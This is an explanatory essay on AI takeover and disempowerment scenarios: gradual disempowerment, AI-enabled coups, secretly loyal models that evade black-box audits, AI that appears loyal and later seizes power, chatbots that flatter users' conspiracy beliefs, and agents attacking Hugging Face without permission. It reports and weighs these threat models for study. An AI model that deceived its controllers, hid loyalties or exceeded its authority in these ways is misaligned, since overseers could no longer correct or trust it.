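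### Earlier versions of the argument

Paul Christiano, who now warns of a takeover within a few years, described a slower failure in *What failure looks like* (March 2019). He argued that machine learning is best at goals that are easy to measure over short periods, because a developer can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that raise the score. His examples were that lowering the number of reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, and that persuading someone is easier than helping them work out what is true.

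Christiano expects this gap to widen as AI improves. A police force that aims for fewer complaints might first solve more crimes and later learn to hide its failures and discourage people from complaining. People could fix such measures for a while, but eventually the system would become too complex for them to understand. He doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed something had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a time.

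Christiano attributes this to a failure of alignment, so someone who is confident that AI will be aligned can reject his story on those grounds, but not the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch moved the focus from individual systems to competition between firms. He imagines software that advises managers and gradually replaces them. Firms that refuse to use it fall behind. The automated firms trade materials, buildings and machines with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone else.

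In one version of the story, regulators demand detailed reports from these firms. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. By the time people ask their governments to shut the firms down, doing so would mean a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them. The firms eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need to survive.

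Critch tells the story three times, changing which jobs and institutions automate first. It ends the same way each time because the pressure to compete remains. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If somebody distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, correcting or closing one company would not change where the economy was heading.

Critics have asked why firms whose AI systems served their shareholders would let those shareholders starve. Critch answers that boards would tell their automated chief executives to stop checking in with them, because checking in is slow. Every board might prefer that all firms slowed down, but the boards would fail to agree to do so.

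Competition gives a stronger reason to expect relative disempowerment, in which owners lose their say, than absolute disempowerment, in which they run out of food. A firm that waited for humans to approve each decision could lose its whole market to rivals that decided in seconds. But feeding everyone would cost a vastly richer economy very little.

### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) supports the argument with evidence from countries that depend on natural resources. Most governments get their money from people's work, so they gain from paying for schools, roads and reliable courts. An oil state needs only enough workers to extract and ship its oil, so its rulers get little financial return from educating everyone else. Drago and Laine think that governments and companies would face the same incentive if AI did most of the work.

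Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022 taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 per cent of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had taken hold if other governments came to rely as heavily on taxes from companies that make or use AI.

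But some oil states have treated their people much better than others. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine cite, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway has saved more than $1.7 trillion of its oil money in a public fund.

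Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it discovered oil. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers spent money on welfare to keep power because they faced a credible threat of revolt. So a government that doesn't need its people's labour may still serve them if they can vote it out or overthrow it.

Drago and Laine reply that AI would make revolt much harder, because governments could use it to find organisers early and could send cheap drones against an uprising. They also note that rulers of oil states have a reason to develop other industries because oil runs out, while AI doesn't run out and so gives rulers no such reason. These are reasonable predictions, but the record of oil states can't confirm them. The comparison with oil states mainly describes powerful humans neglecting other humans. Humans would be dethroned only if the powerful also handed their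 own decisions to AI.

### A firm, its regulator and its voters

An invented example shows how reasonable choices could add up to a loss of control. A home insurer starts using an AI system to set prices and settle claims. At first its staff check every decision. They rarely find a mistake, and customers like getting their money in minutes instead of weeks. Rival insurers stop checking their AI systems' decisions and cut prices, so this insurer does the same. A few years later nobody at the company can explain why a particular house costs what it does to insure.

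A regulator used to read a company's pricing formula once a year. Prices now change every hour and depend on thousands of factors, so the regulator buys an AI system to review them. The system finds more errors than the old inspectors did. When those inspectors retire, the regulator has no good reason to replace them.

Voters in a coastal town notice that their insurance premiums have doubled. They ask their AI assistants whether the increase is fair and which candidate has the better plan. The assistants read the regulator's reports, which the regulator's AI system wrote, and say the prices reflect the risk of flooding. That may well be true, and the answer is probably better informed than any the voters would have reached themselves.

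Each party has saved money or time, but the checks between them are now weaker. Suppose that the insurer, the regulator and the voters each catch half of all serious pricing errors. If their checks are independent, 12.5 per cent of these errors get past all three (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If all three rely on AI systems that miss the same errors, the figure rises to 50 per cent.

A minister who suspects a problem can order an inquiry, but the regulator has no inspectors left to run it. The regulator has to rely on the insurer, whose staff rely on the pricing system for answers. To restore the old arrangement, the insurer would have to hire and train staff while its rivals undercut it. The regulator would need years to rebuild its expertise, and voters would have to support the expense without clear evidence that anything was wrong.

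One industry in this position falls far short of dethronement. A court could still order changes, a foreign regulator that had kept its experts could help, and the town could set up its own insurer. Humanity would lose control only if the same thing happened across most important institutions, including those that might otherwise intervene.

### Evidence from chatbot use

The best data on individuals come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot. Two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

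An AI model first removed conversations with no bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated three risks in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. The risks were that the chatbot might distort the user's beliefs, make moral judgements for the user, or take over actions that should express the user's values, such as writing a message that ends a relationship. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's rating, which is a fairly loose test on a four-level scale.

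The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the chatbot had written.

| What Sharma and colleagues measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
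| Moderate or severe risk of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about health or about society and culture | About 5% each |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day of the kind in the table's first row. In the worst cases, the chatbot agreed with users who believed there was a conspiracy against them, or wrote romantic messages that users seem to have sent word for word. The rate of actual harm is probably higher than the table suggests, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never go back to say so.

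In conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, and the increase could reflect a change in who left ratings. Users also gave conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than average. Training chatbots to please people in the short term may therefore reward behaviour that weakens people's judgement.

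The study measures whether people see their situation accurately and act on their own values within it. By this standard, a prisoner who understands the prison and keeps to their principles is empowered, and a president who believes a chatbot's conspiracy theory is not. The study is therefore still far from showing that humans are losing collective control. Sharma and colleagues say the loss that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes is more permanent and structural, because people would have fewer ways to influence institutions.

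They do suggest how one could lead to the other. Before AI systems compete with humans directly, teams of humans and AI assistants will compete with humans working alone. If the teams win because they are faster, and their human members mostly approve what the AI proposes, important work could stop reflecting what people value even though humans still officially do it. The study did not test this. All its conversations came from one company's consumer service, and it did not observe anyone in a workplace or a ministry.

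Employment figures bear more directly on the economic part of the argument. A fall in employment would fit it, but could also have other causes, such as higher interest rates or companies hiring too many people a few years earlier.

Even if AI caused such a fall, the people who missed out on jobs could still vote, and might be angry enough to do so. A lasting fall in workers' share of national income, together with signs that governments had become less responsive to workers, would be stronger evidence for the argument.

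### Whether people would resist

People have often fought back against technologies that threatened their livelihoods. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that gradual scenarios overlook this. The paper examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

Jedlička's main complaint is that these scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In them, companies replace workers, grow richer and use the money to replace more workers. But replacing workers also makes people angry enough to form unions, strike and elect politicians who promise to stop it. Jedlička thinks the scenarios portray people as passive without properly explaining why they would fail to act. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and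 to screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than earlier generations did.

He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds. The European Union has strong protections for workers, and the Communist Party can control how China uses AI. Gradual disempowerment is supposed to be global and permanent, so it would have to happen despite all these differences.

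People's expectations of powerful AI could change what happens. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. By contrast, if enough people believed they were about to lose control to AI, they might force governments to prevent it. He calls such a break a "social singularity", and it could come before the technology people fear.

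Kulveit and colleagues suggest that resistance might fail because companies could use their growing wealth to influence both governments and public opinion. The best reply to Jedlička builds on this by noting that resistance usually works because the people resisting have something that others need. Screenwriters can shut down a studio that needs their scripts, but a strike would have no effect if AI already did the strikers' work. Christiano adds that a country that slowed down on its own would soon fall behind others economically and militarily. People also have to notice a loss before they fight it, and the users in Anthropic's study tended to like the conversations that put their judgement at risk.

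This reply is much stronger for the later stages of the process than for the beginning. People still do most of the work, pay most of the taxes and, in many countries, choose their governments. If they became alarmed soon enough, they could use this power to keep it, for example by requiring regulators to retain human experts. Even an autocrat may share wealth when revolt is a real threat, as in Oman.

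Jedlička's critique is therefore a good reason to doubt that humans would slide smoothly and inevitably into disempowerment, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. He accepts that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a government may come out stronger after crushing a revolt. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it. By then, people might have much less bargaining power.

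## The view that the people who command AI would rule

Some researchers think a handful of humans would rule a world with advanced AI. A company head, a general or a president could use AI to do the work that rulers have always needed other people to do, and would then have little reason to seek anyone's consent. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the fullest case for this in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their argument is about AI systems that beat the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. No AI system came close to this when they wrote.

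### What rulers need from other people

Soldiers and other elites staged more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions were sometimes enough, because the rest of the army stayed out. But someone has to persuade those battalions to take part, and the new ruler then needs officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the country running. Forethought regards people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as one of history's main checks on power.

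A German coup in March 1920 failed for this reason. Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, and General Walther von Lüttwitz took Berlin with several thousand armed men, and the elected government fled. Workers answered with a general strike that stopped the trains and cut off electricity. Senior civil servants refused to follow Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not give him money. Kapp gave up after four days.

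Kapp had enough soldiers, but too few clerks, bankers and railway workers would work for him. If AI systems had run the ministries, the payments and the power stations for him, he might have outlasted the strike. But Kapp also benefited at first when much of the regular army refused to fire on fellow soldiers to defend the government. Robots that reliably upheld the constitution would have stopped him on the first morning. So automation could protect a government or overthrow it, depending on whom the systems obey.

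Large projects also need many people. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. Anyone who recruits on that scale has to convince people that the work is at least acceptable, and some of them may reveal it. An AI workforce could remove both the need to persuade people and the risk of leaks.

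### How AI could help someone seize power

A leader might obtain AI systems that openly obey him alone, even if he did not plot to do so at the start. Forethought imagines a country that rushes to replace soldiers with robots as tension with a rival grows. The head of state argues that the robots should obey their commander-in-chief, so the developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, without settling which comes first. The omission makes no difference until he gives an illegal order and some of the robots carry it out. Amodei gives a similar warning about automated drones in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, arguing that trained humans are more likely than drones to object to unlawful orders.

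AI systems might also have a secret loyalty, advancing someone else's interests while appearing to serve an institution. The person most likely to instill one is an executive at a leading AI company. Once AI does most of the company's research, the executive might not need a human accomplice, and each generation of systems could pass the loyalty on to the next, including systems that an army later buys. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes tests on models deliberately built with such loyalties. Auditors who could only question the models mostly missed the loyalties, while checks on the training data worked much better.

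A few people might instead have exclusive access to models far stronger than anyone else's. They could use these for political strategy, propaganda or hacking, even if the army had not automated anything. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and those months would give them a larger lead if progress sped up. Exclusive access also makes secret loyalties more dangerous, because outsiders with weaker AI would struggle to find them.

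A usurper needs only capable AI systems that obey him and a position from which to direct them. The systems don't have to seek power themselves. Solving alignment would remove most of the danger that AI systems seize power for themselves, but it could also give whoever controls them a workforce that never refuses. Training the systems to refuse illegal orders would help only if that person could not undo the training.

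In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. More than half of that risk comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two most likely routes are that an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI and that an elected leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 per cent.

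AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* gives its team's guesses of the chance that a chief executive would become dictator if humans avoided an AI takeover, which range from 2 to 20 per cent. Both sets of figures rest largely on intuition and leave out futures in which AI systems take over. Someone who was sure that superintelligence was coming, but thought alignment had only an even chance of succeeding, would have to halve the 23 per cent to 11.5 before comparing it with an estimate of AI takeover.

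### Whether the ruler would stay in command

If such a coup succeeded and the AI systems stayed obedient, almost everyone would lose power to the few people commanding the systems, so AI would not have dethroned humans. Those people's control might not last, however, because replacing soldiers and officials with AI also removes the people who could tell them whether the AI really obeys them.

Forethought accepts that someone might stage a coup with AI systems that only appear loyal. The coup could succeed for a while, until the systems took power themselves. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, argues that anyone who attempted this would make an AI takeover very easy, because they would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use humans to control it.

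The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its scenario has the same weakness. It assumes that developers can give AI the goals they want, but that nobody can confidently check what goals it has. An executive therefore can't be sure that his AI is loyal, because loyal AI helping him to power looks the same from the outside as disloyal AI using him to gain power itself. The project hopes that this uncertainty will deter people from trying. It is less likely to deter an executive who has great faith in his engineers or who expects a rival to act first.

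The same LessWrong commenter suggests, more reassuringly, that if AI systems took over a country on someone's instructions and then handed him the power, that would be evidence that alignment was working. The evidence would be imperfect, because a system that planned to take power later might hand it over while it needed the ruler's legal authority or his factories.

A ruler could have little control even over AI systems that obey him. If they made a million decisions a day in his name and he reviewed a hundred, he would have to rely on AI summaries for the rest, much as the insurer's staff relied on their pricing system. Forethought expects that coup leaders could use AI to pursue their goals far into the future. If the systems kept enforcing a ruler's instructions after he died and nobody alive could change them, humans would have been dethroned even though the systems had always obeyed.

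A ruler who wanted to avoid this could keep some independent experts to inspect the AI and a successor with the authority to redirect it. But those people could also expose or replace him. One-person rule is therefore likely to lead to AI rule unless alignment is very reliable, and even then it could do so when the ruler dies.

### Rivals, courts and divided control

A company that tried to seize power would face rivals with similar technology. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for about two years. She expects a lead of that length to matter far more once AI speeds up AI research. If the leader's research ran at ten times today's pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of current progress. The government might then have to rely on the leading company's AI to protect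 it from that same AI. But 80,000 Hours points out that the acceleration might also end quickly and let the others catch up.

The company would also have to overcome its own government, which could notice its growing power and step in. Mainly for this reason, nonplus gives a low figure for company leaders acting alone. In the LessWrong discussion of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a reader tentatively doubts that secretly loyal AI could raise an executive's chances of taking over more than about tenfold through subtle manipulation. If the chances started at one in a thousand, a tenfold rise would bring them to only about 1 per cent. A government strong enough to stop a company would offer much less protection against its own leader.

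Other countries are a further obstacle. By 80,000 Hours' figures, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent, so someone who took over one institution could still be far from ruling the world. Forethought answers that a coup in the country that leads in AI might be enough, if rapid progress had given that country overwhelming power over the rest. The argument about states, like the one about companies, therefore depends largely on the size of the lead.

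Courts have no troops, so their rulings work only if officials and soldiers obey them. Amodei suggests giving judges or a legal review panel an off switch for autonomous weapons, and would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons at home. Forethought also favours off switches and court vetoes, but sees a danger in training AI systems to defer completely to any committee, even a court. Human officers would probably ignore a supreme court that declared itself the government, but fully deferential systems would obey it. Courts are also slow. Qureshi reports that Hadshar doubts that checks and balances that evolved over centuries at human speed will carry over to AI.

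Companies can divide control among their own staff. Forethought recommends assigning different stages of development to different teams, requiring several people to approve access to models without safeguards, and checking regularly that nobody has altered the weights. A determined chief executive could try to abolish these rules, but they would still help if, as Forethought suspects, many people would seize power only when they had an easy opportunity.

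AI Futures Project thinks that a sufficiently concerned government could stop executives from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. That is plausible, since the government would be looking for tampering by known people in known buildings, but it would have to want to look. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House on 29 September 2026. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to punish the companies.

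Control can also look more divided than it is. Some rulers split their armed forces so that no unit can seize power alone. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that dividing control of AI in a similar way works only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Suppose a country gives its supreme court, parliament and army separate off switches for an AI system. If all three switches run through the same cloud provider, that provider can disable them all.

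### Concentrating or spreading development

Some measures against AI takeover would make it easier for a human to seize power. One such proposal is to merge the leading companies' work into a single national project. With less pressure from rivals, developers could spend more time on safety. They could also improve security against thieves and against AI systems that try to copy themselves elsewhere.

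But a single project would leave nobody outside it with the expertise to check its systems for secret loyalties. With no competitors, it would have less reason to share its best models, and the government and army would depend on one supplier. Forethought therefore advises against centralising unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

If several companies stayed level, they could check each other's systems, and none could easily overpower the rest. But Cotra warns that a tighter race leaves less room for work on alignment and control. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with a third party verifying both.

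Her first rule would reduce exclusive access, but it would put very dangerous capabilities on sale. For capabilities such as advanced hacking and weapons design, Forethought proposes a compromise in which auditors, several government bodies and legislators from all the main parties would have access or oversight, but the public would not. This would be much safer than giving one leader sole access, though each additional person with access is another possible source of leaks.

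The number of developers is a poor guide to how concentrated power is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that the result depends partly on whether people can hold decision-makers to account and contest their decisions. A single project that answered to a legislature, the courts and allied governments could be harder to misuse than three companies that each obeyed one person. However, without strong AI of their own, the overseers would have to rely on the project's account of what its systems were doing.

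A few measures reduce both risks. Searching a model for hidden goals can catch goals that somebody planted as well as those that arose by accident. Security that resists a company's own executives would also make it harder for rogue agents to tamper with the next model.

Where the two aims conflict, the better choice depends on how difficult alignment is. If it is very difficult, a usurper's systems would probably not stay loyal anyway, which strengthens the case for slowing down under close supervision. AI Futures Project thinks that a government-led slowdown would make a chief executive less likely to seize power, because officials would be watching the company. But it would also bring the technology closer to heads of government, who account for most of the risk in nonplus's estimate. If alignment turns out to be easy, a race is less dangerous, and the case for keeping several independent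 developers is much stronger.

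## The view that AI will stay under human control

Some researchers expect AI to become very powerful and people to stay in charge of it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over several decades, and they call it "normal" in the same sense that electricity and the internet are normal technologies. They reject the idea of AI as a kind of separate species that shapes its own future.

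### Why ability may not bring power

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is not the same as power. Power is the ability to change one's surroundings, and it takes tools, money, legal authority and other people's cooperation.
2. AI systems get these things when people and organisations let them.
3. Organisations are slow to do so in high-stakes work, and they can restrict and monitor a system without knowing whether its goals are good.
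4. So people will remain in control even if AI keeps improving quickly.

Human history supports the first premise. People had brains much like today's for well over 100,000 years before they began to farm or write. They became powerful by building up tools and institutions over many generations, so humanity's power over chimpanzees is weaker evidence that raw intelligence brings power than it seems. AI is also a tool, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's abilities to grow with it as machines improve.

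*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) uses doctors as an example for the third premise. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but this included jobs such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. A doctor who let a chatbot choose treatments could face a malpractice suit or professional discipline, and a better chatbot would not change that. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are now obvious.

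The LessWrong discussion *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes a debate over the objection that arguments for AI risk also seem to apply to corporations. A large company has far more skill and money than any individual and pursues its own goals, but companies have not dethroned humans. However, companies rely on people who can refuse orders, and a company staffed by AI agents would lack that check.

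Critics dispute all three premises. *Precedents for the unprecedented*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that whoever is better at planning, persuasion and coordination ends up controlling resources and institutions, and then rebuilds them so that nobody can reverse the change. On this view, the gap between ability and power is only temporary. That is too simple as a rule about people, since the cleverest person in a country rarely runs it. It may fit AI better, because an AI could make a million copies of itself and a person can't.

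The second premise leaves out theft. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone's permission. Decisions about what an AI system may do limit it only as far as computer security enforces them.

The most common reply to the third premise is that competition will push people to give AI the power that sceptics expect them to withhold. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modelled firms racing to develop advanced AI and found that the outcome may depend as much on economics as on technology, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

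An article on the national security website Lawfare questions whether there is a race to win. It argues that weapons developed in one country have always spread to others, and that digital technology is easier to copy than a bomber. If so, neither the United States nor China could win for good, and a temporary lead would bring little benefit. Governments that believed this would have less reason to cut corners.

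But this works better for governments than for companies, which can lose customers to faster rivals even in a contest that never ends. A law can remove that pressure by binding every rival equally, as malpractice law binds every doctor, but governments have to be willing to pass one. Another Lawfare article describes how concern about AI safety grew within the G7, a group of rich democracies, and then gave way to messages about prosperity. So the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on can weaken for political reasons.

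Even slow adoption could end in a loss of control, through gradual disempowerment. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing share of human work. That would prevent gradual disempowerment if the people doing the work could still judge and overrule the systems. The staff of the invented insurer were officially responsible for doing this, but by the end they no longer could.

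### Faster progress and the same bottlenecks

In November 2026, after a year of rapid progress, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The three expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates research on AI. They still think that people and organisations will set the pace of change in society.

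The reasoning is that a new capability affects society only after someone has turned it into a product, people have learned to use it, and organisations and laws have adapted. These steps happen at human speed, so developing capabilities faster makes only a limited difference. For example, AI might discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years.

Kapoor and colleagues don't want to keep every such bottleneck. They ask whether drug testing could safely be faster, and they criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake. This is in tension with the earlier argument, because reforms that speed up adoption also leave people less time to notice mistakes. Their answer is resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect very capable models to be widely available, so they treat alignment as only one of many defences.

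Bottlenecks slow some uses of AI much more than others. The need for regulatory approval slows a drug company but not a criminal or a rogue AI agent. Bottlenecks are therefore a better reason to expect AI to transform hospitals and ministries slowly than to expect no takeover attempts. Some security experts doubt, however, that agents could take over the internet.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. They asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. If the gap lasts, it matters for takeover, because deceiving a government for years is an extremely open-ended task. However, much of AI research is easy to check. A developer can measure whether a change makes a model faster or more accurate, so agents that write poor papers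 might still speed up AI research a great deal.

### Four ways humanity could survive

Other sceptics start from different premises. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) offers a useful way to organise their views. It begins with the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that at least one of these claims is false. The paper identifies four main ways one of them could be false, and each corresponds to the failure of a condition of dethronement.

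| Survival story | What happens | Condition that fails | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientists never manage to build extremely powerful AI | Capability | Huge amounts of money and talent are going into building it |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Capability, by choice | Every country gains by continuing while others stop |
| Alignment | Powerful systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity | Propensity | Systems and people compete for resources and control |
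| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Deployment | Small risks add up over a long time |

Humanity could survive in this sense without staying in control. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of personal autonomy as failures to survive. Under their definition, humanity would still survive if AI systems dethroned it and held political power but left people free in their private lives.

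**Technical plateau.** The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI could set off an intelligence explosion of the kind I. J. Good described. An explosion requires each improvement to lead to another that is at least comparably large. If each round of improvement is 80 per cent as large as the last, all the rounds together add up to only five times the first, whereas at 120 per cent the total grows without limit. But research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, and faster thinking doesn't remove physical limits such as the time it takes to make chips. Thorstad therefore concludes that growth is more likely to slow down than to accelerate.

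This is a serious objection to arguments that rely on superhuman intelligence, but not to Karnofsky's argument from numbers. Cappelen and colleagues likewise think that millions of human-level systems could threaten humanity if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. Even if progress slows, it could level off well above human ability.

Some sceptics go further and call superintelligence incoherent, because intelligence is a mixture of abilities, such as learning, reasoning and using language, and there may be no single scale for combining them. Bostrom responds by imagining a mind that has the same thoughts as a human, but a trillion times faster. Such a mind would be far more capable than any person, however intelligence is defined.

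**Cultural plateau.** A ban would have to last for thousands of years to protect humanity over the period that Cappelen and colleagues consider. Governments could ban systems stronger than today's, though the line would be hard to draw. They could also ban machine learning altogether, or restrict the specialised chips that large models need. Any ban would first require enough people to agree that AI was dangerous. Governments and companies would then have to give up AI's benefits while trusting their rivals to do the same.

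Agreement about the danger has grown. In 2024 Amodei told an interviewer that there was no emergency, only a line on a graph that "weirdos like me" believed in. By September 2026 he was publicly warning of a takeover of the internet. The race between countries is harder to fix than disagreement about the danger, because a country that believes AI is dangerous may also believe it is more dangerous if a rival has it.

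Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the more plausible routes to a ban. A larger accident is more likely to lead to a ban, but less likely to happen. The accident would also have to be clearly the fault of an AI system, with a cause that engineers couldn't fix with a small change. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody has banned them.

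Preventing a small disaster could therefore make a larger one more likely. For example, a safety measure might stop an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody would then be alarmed enough to ban further research, and in 2040 a stronger system could get past the same measure and destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues suggest preparing to turn any accident that does happen into a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

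Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred propose that anger over lost jobs could have the same effect, which resembles Jedlička's prediction that people will resist. In reply, Cappelen and colleagues point out that unhappy American workers have little influence over Chinese policy, and that any country that carried on would gain a large economic lead. They find few cases of worker unrest permanently stopping automation. One small exception is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol.

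Yann LeCun argues that people see intelligent humans seeking power and mistakenly expect intelligent machines to do the same. In his view, humans often want power because they evolved as a social species in which status mattered, a history machines don't share. Engineers can choose a machine's goals and build in guardrails that constrain its plans. He concludes that machines could become much more intelligent than people and still do what people want.

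His conclusion depends heavily on how developers build the machines. He has proposed a design in which engineers write the objectives directly, but companies don't build today's language models that way. The usual argument that AI would seek power because power helps with most goals also doesn't depend on an inborn drive, although some philosophers doubt that the argument is as general as its supporters think.

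Cappelen and colleagues add that companies want AI workers that help them beat competitors, so they will train systems to work for some people against others. Systems that had no interest in humans would not solve the problem for long. If such systems left Earth to explore space, companies would build others that stayed.

The philosopher Rory Svarc replies that conflict need not lead to destruction, since countries often have conflicting goals without wiping each other out. Cappelen and colleagues agree in part, but think peace between countries relies on each being able to hurt the other. People may not be able to deter vastly more powerful AI systems. If they can't, even a peaceful settlement would be on the systems' terms, which is enough for dethronement.

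**Oversight.** Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without aligning it, and that this doesn't look especially hard. They would use tools familiar from other industries, including auditing, fail-safes and giving each system only the access its task requires.

Cappelen and colleagues are much more pessimistic, because every oversight tool depends on something that can fail, such as a tired supervisor or a faulty off switch. If oversight had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of a disaster would be 3 per cent over 30 years and 63 per cent over 1,000. The objection therefore gives strong reason to doubt that oversight will work for ever, but weaker reason to expect disaster in the next few decades. However, the annual risk may not stay constant, because each new capability could outpace existing safeguards for a while, and developers tend to respond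 to a safe system by building a more powerful one.

Aligned AI systems could also help to control misaligned ones. The philosopher Leonard Dung describes futures in which they do, and Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a possible fifth story. Suppose 60 per cent of powerful systems are aligned. If the two groups bargain, humanity might get about 60 per cent of the resources, which most people would prefer to a 60 per cent chance of everything. But the groups might fight instead, and the aligned systems might be weaker because making them safe had reduced their abilities. People would remain in charge only if the systems protecting them still followed their instructions.

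### What the four stories add up to

Humanity needs only one of the four stories to come true. To estimate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each one fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They illustrate this with several imaginary people:

| Person | Technical plateau succeeds | Cultural plateau succeeds | Alignment succeeds | Oversight succeeds | Humanity is destroyed |
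|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They consider the strong optimist's numbers unreasonable and conclude that the risk is at least 5 per cent. To keep the risk at or below 5 per cent, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80 per cent still has to give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75 per cent.

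Dung objects that the list may leave out other ways to survive, so the method gives only an upper bound on the risk. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that the list leaves out much. An omission could still matter near the threshold. A fifth story with a 20 per cent chance of success would cut the moderate optimist's estimate of the risk from 6.25 per cent to 5 per cent.

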